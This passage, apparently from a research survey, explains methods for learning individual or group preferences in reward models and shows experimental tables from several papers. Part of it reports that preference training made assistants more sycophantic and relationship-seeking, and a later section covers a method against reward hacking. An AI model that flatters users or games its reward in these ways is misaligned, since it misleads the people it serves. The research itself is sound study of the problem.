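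Suppose someone chose the blunt answer in two of eight comparisons, a rate of 0.25. If true rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 around the average of 0.7, k is 4.25, the person's votes get a weight of 0.65, and the estimate is 0.41. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, k is 20, the weight falls to 0.29, and the estimate is 0.57. The same eight votes therefore lead to an estimated preference for gentle answers in the more varied population and a mild preference for blunt ones in the less varied population.

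The method assumes that the person comes from the population used to compute the average, and that the developer knows nothing else that distinguishes this person from others in it. It also needs an estimate of Var(p), which requires several votes per person.

Partial pooling reduces the average error over everyone, but it can increase the error for people with unusual tastes. In the population with a standard deviation of 0.2, someone who chooses blunt answers only 10% of the time would get an average estimate of 31% after eight votes. The population average is also a poor starting point if the population consists of two camps, because it describes nobody. A developer who knows about the camps would do better to work out which one a person belongs to.

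### Inferring a person's type

Suppose half of people belong to a group that chooses blunt answers 80% of the time, and the other half to a group that chooses them 20% of the time. A new user answers three comparisons on different prompts and chooses the blunt answer each time. If the answers are independent given the user's group, each is four times as likely from the first group as from the second, so the odds are

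$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^3=64 \text{ to } 1$$

The user therefore has a 98% probability of belonging to the first group. Three votes alone would be little evidence about a person, but they are enough here because thousands of other people's votes have already shown what the two groups are like.

The odds also depend on the group's size. If only 2% of people belonged to the group that likes blunt answers, the odds that someone belonged to it after choosing three blunt answers would be 64 to 49, only slightly better than even.

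The calculation also fails if the user belongs to neither group, because it only compares the two groups with each other and doesn't test whether either fits. Someone who has no preference and tosses a coin will choose three blunt answers one time in eight, and the formula will still give odds of 64 to 1 that they belong to the group that likes blunt answers. More data makes this worse. Over 100 comparisons, a 55–45 split in favor of blunt answers is ordinary for a coin-tosser, but it gives odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, that they belong to that group.

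A developer can check the fit when the history is long, because a member of the 80% group would almost never choose as few as 55 blunt answers in 100. Three answers are too few for this check, so allowing for other types of people helps more. If a third of people had no preference and the rest were split evenly between the other two groups, a user who made three blunt choices would have a 79% probability of being in the 80% group, instead of 98%.

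### Variational preference learning

In practice, nobody gives the developer a list of user types. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to learn how users differ and where each new user fits. The model represents each user by a short list of numbers, z, which stands for the hidden context behind their choices.

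1. A language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding.
2. An encoder reads several comparisons by the same user, including which answers they chose, and returns a probability distribution for z.
3. A reward network takes a value of z drawn from that distribution, together with the embedding of a new answer, and returns a score for that user.

The developer trains the encoder and the reward network together to maximise

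$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C)}\left[\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected}\mid z)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

C is the set of the user's comparisons, q is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is the prior, the distribution assumed for a user about whom nothing is known. The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's other choices. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. It discourages firm conclusions about a user unless they improve the predictions, much like the pull towards the average in partial pooling.

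The method needs no demographic data, but it needs several votes from each annotator. A later variational method, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), splits each user's comparisons into one set for inferring their preferences and another for computing the reward, so each user must supply enough votes for both.

Personal rewards are also hard to put on a common scale. Votes don't show how much one user cares compared with another, and Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards of very different sizes, which made reinforcement learning harder. They therefore replaced each raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that answer to the others in the data, which is the Borda count calculated for one user at a time.

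The researchers first tested the method on simulated robots. In a maze where different users wanted the robot to reach different places, the standard reward model averaged their wishes and sent the robot to the wrong place. With variational preference learning, the robot did about as well as one that had been told the right goal.

For language models, they built datasets with simulated users. In Pets, two users agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree about the middle two. The other datasets come from UltraFeedback, whose AI labels score each answer on several qualities. One version has two types of user, one that cares only about helpfulness and one that cares only about honesty, and another version has four types. The table shows how often each reward model predicted a user's choice correctly.

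| Dataset and language model | Bradley-Terry | Distributional | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs (GPT-2) | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, disputed pairs only (GPT-2) | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two types (GPT-2) | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, two types (Llama 2 7B) | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback, four types (GPT-2) | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

In the first row, the Bradley-Terry model predicts 95% of all choices but gets many of the disputed ones wrong, so overall accuracy is again misleading. The scores near 50% for two types are less informative about standard reward models, because the researchers had removed the pairs on which the types agreed. Without information about the user, a model can't do much better than chance on the remaining pairs.

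For UltraFeedback, each user answered between two and eight questions from a fixed set. Poddar and colleagues also flipped some of these answers at test time to imitate less consistent people. The method still beat the alternatives with 25% of answers flipped, especially when users had answered more questions. With 50% flipped, it did no better than Bradley-Terry because the answers contained no information. The earlier example shows why moderate noise is tolerable, since flipping a quarter of the answers reduces the odds after three blunt choices from 64:1 to about 6:1, which still favours the right group.

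These results show that the method can recognise types of user included in its training, but every simulated test user followed one of the training rules, so we don't know how well it would work for someone who fits none of them. Accuracy also fell from 75% with two types to 61% with four, which is a concern because real people's preferences probably don't fall into just four types. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to create their own data because no large realistic dataset existed, and that a fixed questionnaire is less convenient than learning from ordinary conversation.

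### Group reward models and the worst-off group

A developer who can't learn every person's preferences may still have enough data for groups. MaxMin-RLHF, the method by Chakraborty and colleagues that trains for the worst-off group, first has to find the groups. It uses a form of expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each user to whichever reward model gives the highest probability to all of that user's choices.
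2. Retrain each reward model on the users assigned to it.

The developer chooses the number of reward models in advance and repeats the steps until the assignments stop changing. In a test with 60 simulated users drawn equally from two groups, every user was in the right group after the fourth round. Each user counts fully as a member of one group, whether the odds of belonging to it are 64 to 1 or 1.3 to 1. A user who fits neither group is still assigned to one and slightly distorts its reward model.

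The developer then trains the language model in rounds. In each round, the developer calculates every group's average reward, finds the group with the lowest, and updates the language model to raise that group's reward. The rewards must be comparable between groups for this to work, but each reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If one group's scores were all 100 points higher, that group would almost never count as the worst off. The developer therefore has to choose a common zero and scale, and the choice affects whom the method helps.

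Chakraborty and colleagues trained Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, for three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. GPT-4 compared its answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. The table shows how often the trained model won by the standards of the second group in each pair, which is the minority in the 10:1 column.

| Pair of groups | One reward model, groups 1:1 | One reward model, groups 10:1 | MaxMin |
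|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 52.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| P2 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| P3 | 52.6% | 45.0% | 55.6% |

This did not make results worse for the first groups. By their standards, MaxMin's win rates were between 54.5% and 57.8%, slightly above those of both single reward models. With 50 prompts, a win rate can easily be off by 7 points, so the differences within any one pair are uncertain, although MaxMin was ahead in all three pairs.

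The comparison with the 10:1 column may overstate MaxMin's advantage. Chakraborty and colleagues describe finding the groups in data where both were the same size, so the 1:1 column is the fairer baseline, and MaxMin's advantage over it is 2 to 8 points. The experiment also doesn't show how MaxMin would do if the minority had supplied only a small share of the votes.

### What happens when the minority is small

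MaxMin trains a separate reward model for each group and gives priority to the worst-off group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that MaxMin served the minority group badly when that group made up much less than about 20% of the data. The reward model for such a small group is trained on very few comparisons, so the developer doesn't know well what the group wants, even if the rule gives it priority.

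Their remedy is to let groups share what they have in common. If everyone prefers correct answers, the majority's votes can teach the reward model to recognise correctness, and the minority's votes only have to show how much the minority cares about it. In symbols, the list of weights that turns an answer's embedding into a score for group u is

$$\theta_u=B\,w_u$$

B is a matrix with K columns, each representing a trait such as brevity or correctness, and the developer learns it from everybody's comparisons. The K numbers in w_u are the weights the group gives to each trait, and none can be negative. The weights add up to 1, so with two traits the developer has to estimate only one number from a group's votes, instead of one for each dimension of the embedding.

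Mukherjee and colleagues derive limits on the estimation error. MaxMin's limit shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group, while SharedRep's shrinks with the square root of the number in the whole dataset. If the group supplied 200 of 10,000 comparisons, SharedRep's limit would be about one-seventh of MaxMin's, all else being equal.

This can't be true of every group, however. A group that has cast no votes has given no evidence about its own weights, so no number of votes by other people could make its reward model accurate. Sharing reduces how much must be learned from a small group's own votes, but the group still has to cast some.

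The two main experiments used artificial preferences, and a third tested single-turn dialogue. On IMDb, a collection of film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority cared mostly about a positive tone and partly about brevity. On GSM8K, both groups cared somewhat about correctness, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority elaborate, Socratic ones. The table shows how well the answers suited the minority. A model trained on the true preferences scored 0.808 on IMDb and 0.415 on GSM8K.

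| Minority's share of the data | IMDb: MaxMin | IMDb: SharedRep | GSM8K: MaxMin | GSM8K: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

SharedRep did better than MaxMin throughout on IMDb, and on GSM8K when the minority was small. MaxMin did better on GSM8K when the minority was 15% or 20%. This fits the pooling trade-off. Pooling helps a group with little data, but a group with enough data of its own is modeled somewhat less well when its preferences have to be represented through shared traits.

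The GSM8K figures are too irregular to show where the crossover is, though. SharedRep's score fell as the minority's share rose, and MaxMin did worse at 5% than at 1%. More data about a group shouldn't make a model serve it worse, so chance differences between training runs probably explain part of the pattern.

Both main tasks also suited the method because the researchers gave the two groups a trait in common. If the groups wanted entirely different things, there would be nothing to share between them. The researchers also assumed that the developer already knows which group each annotator belongs to.

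### Results with real people

Simulated users have clear preferences and as many votes as the researcher wants. Real preference datasets usually cover many people with little data each, or a few people with a lot. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used one dataset of each kind. The first was PRISM, with 1,287 people and an average of six conversations each. The second, a set of judgements of Reddit summaries, was reduced to 40 people with about 3,750 labelled pairs each. *P-GenRM* (2026) took its test data from PersonalRewardBench, which covers 720 people from PRISM and 131 from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

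Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, provide the clearest test of whether personal reward models help. They write the reward for user u as

$$r_u(A)=\phi(A)^{\top}V(\bar w+\delta_u)$$

φ(A) is the embedding of the answer with its prompt, and V is a set of scoring rules that all users share. The weights w̄ are the same for everyone and δ_u is the personal adjustment. A penalty keeps the adjustments small, which makes this a form of partial pooling. Setting every δ_u to zero shows what the reward model can do without personal information.

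The data came from 200 English-speaking annotators in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. An existing Skywork reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices. Learning the shared weights raised this to about 67%, but adding personal adjustments changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 0.19. Removing the penalty didn't help, and neither did limiting the analysis to people with at least 200 or 250 pairs. The personal adjustments produced no reliable gain on PRISM either.

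For 60 new users, Eldagla and colleagues fitted only the personal adjustment and kept the rest of the model fixed. With five pairs per person, the adjusted predictions were 1.2 points worse than predictions that treated each newcomer as an average user. The difference shrank towards zero with more pairs.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. In a synthetic population, a reward model fitted to a user predicted that user's choices 40 points better than a model fitted to another user. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with the same number of comparisons per person. Too little data therefore cannot by itself explain the missing gain, at least for preferences as strong as the artificial one.

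Real people's tastes may be weaker than that, or the embeddings may not capture them. The embeddings came from a reward model trained to score answers for everybody, and that model may have learned to ignore the features on which people differ. Eldagla and colleagues accept that individual preferences could exist in a form their method doesn't detect.

They also compared their method with LoRe, an earlier method that gives each user a mixture of shared scoring rules. On Community Alignment, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, fewer than the original reward model did, because it had memorised the users' votes instead of learning their tastes. LoRe's creators had reported better results, but they told Eldagla and colleagues that a bug in their data preparation had affected those figures.

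*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) divided 21 workers into two groups and trained a reward model for each. These models were 53.2% and 52.7% accurate, compared with 52.1% for one model trained on both groups, and all three are close to guessing. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that whether a user's profile helps a reward model depends on the underlying language model.

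PRISM-X tested complete assistants instead of reward models. Kirk and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on PRISM's pooled preferences and another that also learned ten extra tokens for each user, built from components that all users share. The participants then talked with these two versions, a generic model, and one prompted with a description of the user, without knowing which was which. They preferred both trained versions to the other two models, but the personalised version was only marginally better than the pooled one.

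The pooled version may already have adapted to people indirectly. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so the prompt carries some information about who is asking. The personal data was also about two years old, and some participants' tastes may have changed.

The same study casts doubt on tests with simulated users. When GPT-4o played each participant using their profile, it ranked the four models in roughly the same order as people did. But it predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow, and its simulated users resembled one another far more than the real ones did. A simulation like this can show which method is better on average, but it doesn't accurately reproduce the individual differences that personalisation depends on.

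### Should models learn personal preferences?

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who doesn't exist. Companies collect comparisons from a few thousand people, then offer the model to billions. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them in all three. Even if 60% of people share the majority's taste in each respect, only 22% share it in all three when the tastes are unrelated.

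She claims that personalisation would improve service for people with unusual preferences without making it worse for anyone else. She cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text tasks. But with real preferences, the gain in PRISM-X was marginal, and five comparisons per person made predictions worse in Eldagla and colleagues' test. Personalisation can do harm when the history is short, unless the model stays close to the pooled estimate until it has enough evidence.

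The remedy for short histories is to collect more data about each person, which raises a serious privacy objection. Gârbacea warns that harmless-looking preferences can reveal someone's politics, health or sexual orientation. She recommends collecting only necessary data and letting users view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. These protections reduce accuracy because a system that keeps less data about a person has to rely more on the average across people.

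Personalised models may also learn to flatter. Suppose someone who has already decided to open a bakery always picks the encouraging answer. Their votes don't show whether they like a gentle tone or want to hear that they are right, and a model that assumes the latter may stop mentioning the risks. In PRISM-X, training on people's preferences made models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and participants rewarded these traits in short conversations. The pooled version was affected too, so the risk comes from training on approval in general, but a personalised model can learn what pleases a particular person.

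Gârbacea adds that a system which satisfies current preferences too well could discourage people from changing their minds, or gradually steer their tastes towards what suits its owner. But she argues that pooled training has the opposite fault of making people's opinions more alike, and cites a finding that long use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. She proposes personalising within limits and continuing to expose users to other views. Her argument answers the claim that pooling is neutral, but it doesn't show that the limits would hold against a company's interest in pleasing its users.

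A developer with little data about a person can start from their age, sex or nationality, but relying on these alone does more harm than letting the person's own choices override them. If 70% of people in an age group like gentle advice, a model that goes by age alone will be wrong about the other 30%. In the earlier example, where one answer is four times as likely from one type of person as from the other, a single blunt choice outweighs a 70–30 expectation that the person prefers gentle advice. People also seem to dislike being judged by their group. Participants in PRISM-X were more favourable to systems that learn from their judgements and stated wishes than to systems that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.

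Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. Gârbacea would let systems adapt style, tone, length and technical level freely, but would require safeguards for adapting on sensitive or value-laden topics. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to others would stay the same for every user. Shared rules also make a system easier to audit, because nobody can inspect a separate version for each of a billion people.

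The boundary isn't always clear, because tone can change content. A gentle answer about the bakery that leaves out the chance of failure differs from the blunt one in content as well as style. The college chatbot presents a similar difficulty. It would be better for it to mention the Pell Grant to every student than only to those from low-income families. A personalised version would suit both groups if it classified them correctly, but it would have to infer family income from a few messages, and a low-income student it misclassified might never learn about the aid. The other students lose little by reading one extra sentence.

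## How to act on each kind of uncertainty

A developer can compare remedies by estimating how many users each would help. Suppose users who ask about the bakery fall into two groups with firm preferences, and a user is satisfied if they get the answer their group prefers. The table shows the expected share of satisfied users. In the first two rows, everyone gets the same answer.

| What the developer knows | After a 3–2 vote | After a 600–400 vote |
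|---|---|---|
| Only these votes | 57% | 60% |
| The exact size of each camp | 66% | 60% |
| Which camp each user belongs to | 100% | 100% |

After five votes, A is the best guess, but there is roughly one chance in three that most people prefer B, so learning what share of people prefer each is worth more than 8 percentage points. After 1,000 votes, the developer knows that most people prefer A, so further votes on the same pair are worth almost nothing and would not help the 40% who prefer B.

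A developer who doesn't know what people want should collect more data and be cautious until it arrives. If people want different things, the developer has to choose whom to serve or how to combine their wishes. More data can't settle that choice, though it can show what people would lose under each option.

### A case with both kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a developer is launching a chatbot in a new country and wants to know whether people there prefer a religious or a secular answer to a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." The developer has eight votes from people there, five for the religious answer and three for the secular one. With a uniform prior, there is about a 75% probability that most people in the country prefer the religious answer. The developer then collects 500 more votes, of which 310 favour the religious answer. With about 62% support for that answer, the developer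 now knows fairly well how the country divides.

Suppose people also rate the answers from 0 to 10. Suppose too that a rating means the same thing whoever gives it, which is a strong assumption. For the last row, assume that answering an extra question lowers every user's rating by one point.

| Answer | Value to those who prefer a religious answer | Value to the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
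| Religious | 9 | 2 | 6.3 |
| Secular | 5 | 8 | 6.1 |
| Ask which the user would like, then give it | 8 | 7 | 7.6 |

If the developer can't ask, majority rule picks the religious answer. Choosing the answer with the highest average gives the same result only if more than 60% of people prefer the religious answer, and there is still an 18% chance that fewer do. A rule that protects the worst-off group picks the secular answer, whatever the size of the groups.

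The choice of rule therefore determines which further data is worth collecting. Under majority rule, the developer can stop collecting votes. Under the highest average, either more votes or more accurate ratings could change the result, while under the worst-off rule only more accurate ratings could. The worst-off rule also suggests the secular answer as a cautious default while the developer has only eight votes, because nobody rates it below 5.

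### What a thousand labels can buy

Annotation for *Skywork-Reward-V2* cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At those prices, a thousand labels cost $100 to $700, but the developer still has to decide how to distribute them.

| Design | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs, one person each | Preferences on many kinds of prompt | Which pairs divide people |
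| 200 pairs, five people each | How often people disagree, and roughly where | Whether the same people would answer the same way again |
| 200 pairs, four people each, one of whom answers twice | How much variation lies between people and how much within them, on average | How opinion splits on any single pair |

Five labels give little information about a single pair. Even if 90% of the population would choose A, there is a 41% chance that five random people won't all agree. Across 200 pairs, the errors average out. For example, if people give the same answer about 85% of the time when asked again, 200 repeats are enough to estimate that rate with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

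Repeated labels also correct mistakes. If each annotator picks the better answer 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of five picks it 94% of the time. With a fixed number of labels, however, repeating them means covering fewer pairs. In the Bayesian linear model, the fifth label on a pair adds as much precision as the first, but only in the one direction in which those two answers differ.

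*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared spreading a fixed labeling budget over many items with concentrating it on fewer, using data about emotions, where annotators often disagree. Spreading the budget was better at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was statistically significant at 14. Extra labels on the same item also helped, with diminishing returns. On one dataset, the first additional vote reduced the prediction error by 0.583 nats and the next by 0.221, so the probability given to the observed votes rose by factors of about 1.8 and 1.25. The paper presents these as findings about particular datasets, not as a general rule.

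More pairs don't always help, however. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the Skywork seed data barely improved performance, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily.

Developers have mostly used their labels for coverage. When Fang and colleagues looked for public preference data with several annotations per comparison, they ended up with four datasets of roughly 8,000 to 40,000 pairs. One compromise is to use 600 of the thousand labels on new pairs and the other 400 on 80 pairs in the third design. This keeps most of the coverage and gives a rough estimate of lasting disagreement.

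### Active learning

Active learning uses the model itself to choose what people label next:

1. The developer trains a reward model on a small set of labelled pairs.
2. For every unlabelled pair in a pool, the developer calculates how useful a label would probably be.
3. People label the highest-ranked pairs.
4. The developer retrains the reward model and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

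The formula in step 2 matters a lot. Suppose every member of an ensemble assigns a 60% chance that A is preferred in the bakery pair. For two drafts of a legal letter, suppose half the members assign a 50% chance that the first draft is preferred, and the other half assign 99%.

| Pair | Total uncertainty | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 0.97 bits | 0 bits |
| Legal letter | 0.82 bits | 0.28 bits |

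If the developer ranks pairs by total uncertainty, the bakery pair comes first. More people vote on it, the split stays at 60–40, and the pair is just as uncertain in the next round. A few hundred contested pairs could use up the whole labeling budget. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty instead puts the legal letter pair first, where more labels can reduce the uncertainty.

Many reward models have the opposite problem and treat contested pairs as settled. Those that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained gave contested pairs almost the same probabilities as pairs that annotators agreed on. Total uncertainty is then low, so nobody is asked to vote on the contested pairs.

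Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023), in *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, proposed a method that addresses both errors, for tasks such as detecting hate speech. It concentrates labels on the examples where the model's entropy and the annotators' entropy differ most. If the model gives two labels even odds and people also split evenly, both entropies are 1 bit and the example needs no more labels. If the model gives even odds but people agree, or the model is 95% sure but people split evenly, the difference is large and the example gets priority. The method reduced the number of annotations needed by at least 24% on average across several datasets.

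The method relies on an estimate of the annotators' entropy, since the developer can't know it before asking them. It can also miss the model's mistakes, because entropy doesn't show which answer is preferred. If the model is 90% sure of A and 90% of people choose B, the two entropies are equal, so the method treats the example as already learned.

Some other methods treat disagreement as error. *Re-Active Learning* weighs the value of relabelling old examples against labelling new ones, on the grounds that all annotators make mistakes. *ActiveLab* (2023) makes the same choice and estimates a consensus label for each example. This is right for an accidental click, but in the bakery example it would mean paying for more votes in search of a consensus that doesn't exist. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that researchers have to rethink how they select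 examples if the variation carries information. *ACTOR* (2023) moves in that direction by giving each annotator a separate output in the model, and reports an advantage over models with a single output.

### Does active learning beat random selection?

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared several epistemic measures and found that active learning gained most from one that measures whether plausible models disagree about the most likely label. This measure is zero when all the models give the same most likely label, so active learning would collect no labels for the bakery pair. For reward models, this may end labeling too soon. Two models that put A's share at 55% and 99% both favor A, but they would lead to very different assistants at τ = 1.

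Other results are less favourable to epistemic measures. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) tested active learning on an emotion task with 23 categories. Selection by mutual information (BALD) collapsed, while selection by total entropy and random selection remained stable. The same model's aleatoric uncertainty tracked fairly well which emotions annotators disagreed about, with correlations of about 0.5 on validation data and 0.3 to 0.4 on test data. A model's uncertainty estimates can evidently describe disagreement fairly well and still be a poor basis for choosing what to label.

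The results for preference data are just as mixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports comparable or better results with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. It builds on the UltraFeedback pipeline, in which an AI model supplies the labels. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that the classical criteria for designing experiments don't suit preference learning, and their algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on real preference datasets. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a method that selects data for direct preference optimization first by the language model's uncertainty and then by the gap between rewards, and found it hard to improve on random selection.

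*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes the most relevant experiment for human data. Its active method matched or beat the other algorithms on most of 12 simulated control tasks with synthetic labels. But when the labels were crowdsourced from humans, no method predicted people's choices well, and no active version beat its random counterpart. The paper leaves data from multiple annotators to future work.

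This pattern makes sense if active learning helps by making up for too little data. A synthetic judge always prefers the same answer, so every label reduces uncertainty about its preferences. People are sometimes careless and sometimes really disagree, so fewer of their labels do this. One experiment can't establish that explanation, but a developer who uses active learning with people should also have them label some randomly chosen pairs as a check. The developer can also use the random pairs, but not pairs chosen for their difficulty, to estimate how often people disagree overall.

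### Lowering uncertain rewards

If a developer can't get more labels in time, they can make training more cautious. The usual way is to subtract a multiple of the uncertainty u from the score r:

$$\tilde r=r-k\,u$$

Suppose one draft of the legal letter scores 1.5 with an uncertainty of 1.0, and another scores 1.2 with an uncertainty of 0.2. With k = 0.5, the scores become 1.0 and 1.1, so the less uncertain draft ranks first. If the language model initially favoured neither draft, then at τ = 0.1 the penalty changes the odds from 20 to 1 for the first draft to 2.7 to 1 for the second. Small penalties can therefore have large effects, and errors in u matter as much as errors in r.

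Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the benefit of accounting for the reliability of reward estimates with a simulation of three possible answers, where the worst answer also had the least reliable estimate. The starting model gave all three equally often. They drew 1,000 sets of noisy estimates and trained a model on each. The model had a 39% chance of ending up worse than it began when training ignored reliability, compared with 0.15% when training took it into account.

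They also prove which small update is least likely to make the model worse, if the errors in the rewards follow a normal distribution. When the errors are independent, the change in an answer's probability should be proportional to

$$\frac{R-b}{\sigma^2}$$

where R is its estimated reward, σ² is the variance of the estimate and b is a baseline for the prompt. An answer whose estimate has twice the standard deviation should move a quarter as far for the same lead. The proof assumes that each answer has one true reward, so it is a remedy for ignorance. If a developer entered the spread of people's opinions as σ², the formula would treat those opinions as errors.

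### URM and filtering

Lou and colleagues tested both penalties and filtering with their uncertainty-aware reward model, URM. URM predicts a mean and a spread for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores for these qualities, and the sum of the variances measures aleatoric uncertainty. Their ensemble, URME, contains three URMs that start from different random values and train on the data in different batches. The largest difference between any two members' rewards measures epistemic uncertainty.

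They built versions on two existing reward models and compared accuracy on RewardBench:

| Version | Built on Skywork | Built on Fsfairx |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Predicts qualities without a spread | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| URM, trained on randomly drawn scores | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| URM, trained by maximum likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |

The main results come from the version trained on randomly drawn scores. Lou and colleagues found that the maximum-likelihood version estimates uncertainty better and used it for the uncertainty tests, although it was less accurate than the version with no spread.

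The researchers tested whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar material by giving the models arithmetic problems, which language models have often been bad at. The members of the ensemble disagreed more, as they should. But URM's spread, which is supposed to represent aleatoric uncertainty, also grew considerably. People don't have different tastes about the result of a sum, so the spread at least partly reflected the model's lack of knowledge, and a developer would be wrong to read it as diversity.

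The spread was still useful as a warning of unreliable rewards. In one experiment, a language model answered 8,000 prompts per round, URM ranked the answers, and the researchers discarded the half of the training pairs with the most uncertainty. The trained model beat one that used the recommended reward model, whereas training without the filter went badly and could even make the model degenerate. In another experiment, they penalised answers whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold during reinforcement learning. The model trained without the penalty won 60.2% of comparisons with its starting version. All three thresholds they tried did better, and the most lenient did best because stricter ones left too few usable answers.

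GPT-4 judged these comparisons without any information about what different users want. The results support filtering out rewards that the model can't estimate well, but they can't show whether the filter also removed answers that some users would have preferred.

### Training for bad outcomes

In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) address the case where people have compared some behaviours far less often than others. They treat each comparison as a vote and use a beta distribution to describe a behaviour's chance of beating an average alternative. The distribution narrows as votes accumulate. They then train the agent with conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk-sensitive objective that averages only the worst outcomes.

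For example, suppose one option won 2 of 3 comparisons and another won 200 of 300. With a uniform prior, the ordinary averages of their plausible win rates are close, at 0.60 and 0.67, but the averages over the worst tenth are 0.24 and 0.62.

In the main experiments, simulated agents could take either a short route through an area where random disturbances pushed them around or a longer, safer route. The table compares standard preference-based training with the new method.

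| Task and method | Average reward | Average over the worst 10% of runs | Steps in the risky area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, standard | 63.2 | 42.3 | 121.2 |
| Maze, uncertainty-aware | 65.4 | 53.1 | 5.2 |
| Ant robot, standard | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58.4 |
| Ant robot, uncertainty-aware | −1,896 | −2,215 | 21.8 |
| Swimmer robot, standard | −2,822 | −4,513 | 332.9 |
| Swimmer robot, uncertainty-aware | −2,913 | −3,498 | 113.6 |

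The robots got slightly less reward on average but much better results in their worst runs. This is a good trade if a bad run breaks the robot.

However, the researchers created the data so that risky routes were also rarely compared, so avoiding rarely compared routes was bound to help. They applied the same argument to language models, reasoning that harmful sentences are rare in training data and therefore uncertain. They fine-tuned two models on a safety dataset, tested them on 280 prompts in 14 categories of harm with GPT-4o as the judge, and found that the method reduced harmful answers. But answers that suit a small group are also rare in the data, so a method that avoids rarely compared answers will avoid these too, unless the developer first collects votes from the people who want them.

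### Discounting for disagreement too

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* goes further and penalises disagreement among annotators alongside the model's own uncertainty. It replaces the estimated value μ of an action with

$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

Here σ_m is the spread of estimates across an ensemble and σ_h is the spread of the annotators' rewards. The experiments used λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, so an action with σ_m = σ_h = 0.5 kept half its value.

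An agent moved around a grid containing traps, which are squares that give a tempting reward but count against the true objective. Three simulated annotators rated each square by adding random error to its true reward. For one of them, the error had a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so annotator disagreement was higher at the traps by design.

On the smallest grid, the researcher switched parts of the method off to see what each contributed:

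| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimates | 16.2 |
| Both estimates, but no discounting | 13.5 |
| Discounting for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounting for model uncertainty only | 4 |
| Discounting for both | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty helped little until the agent acted on it. The model's own uncertainty helped more than annotator disagreement, even though the disagreement directly indicated where the traps were.

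On the largest grid, the method reduced trap visits by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. Another table in the paper lists only 10 visits for the same method, grid and number of episodes, so these figures need checking. The agent's average reward on this grid was 1.23, compared with about 8 for going directly to the goal, which suggests that the agent avoided the traps but often failed to reach the goal.

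The formula also mishandles negative values. Division lowers a positive value but raises a negative one toward zero, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so lowering every score by 3 points could reverse the order of two answers. Subtracting a penalty, as in the earlier formula, avoids this problem.

The paper acknowledges that real annotators have biases, get tired and change their preferences, and that someone needs to test the method with people.

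### Who loses from a penalty on disagreement?

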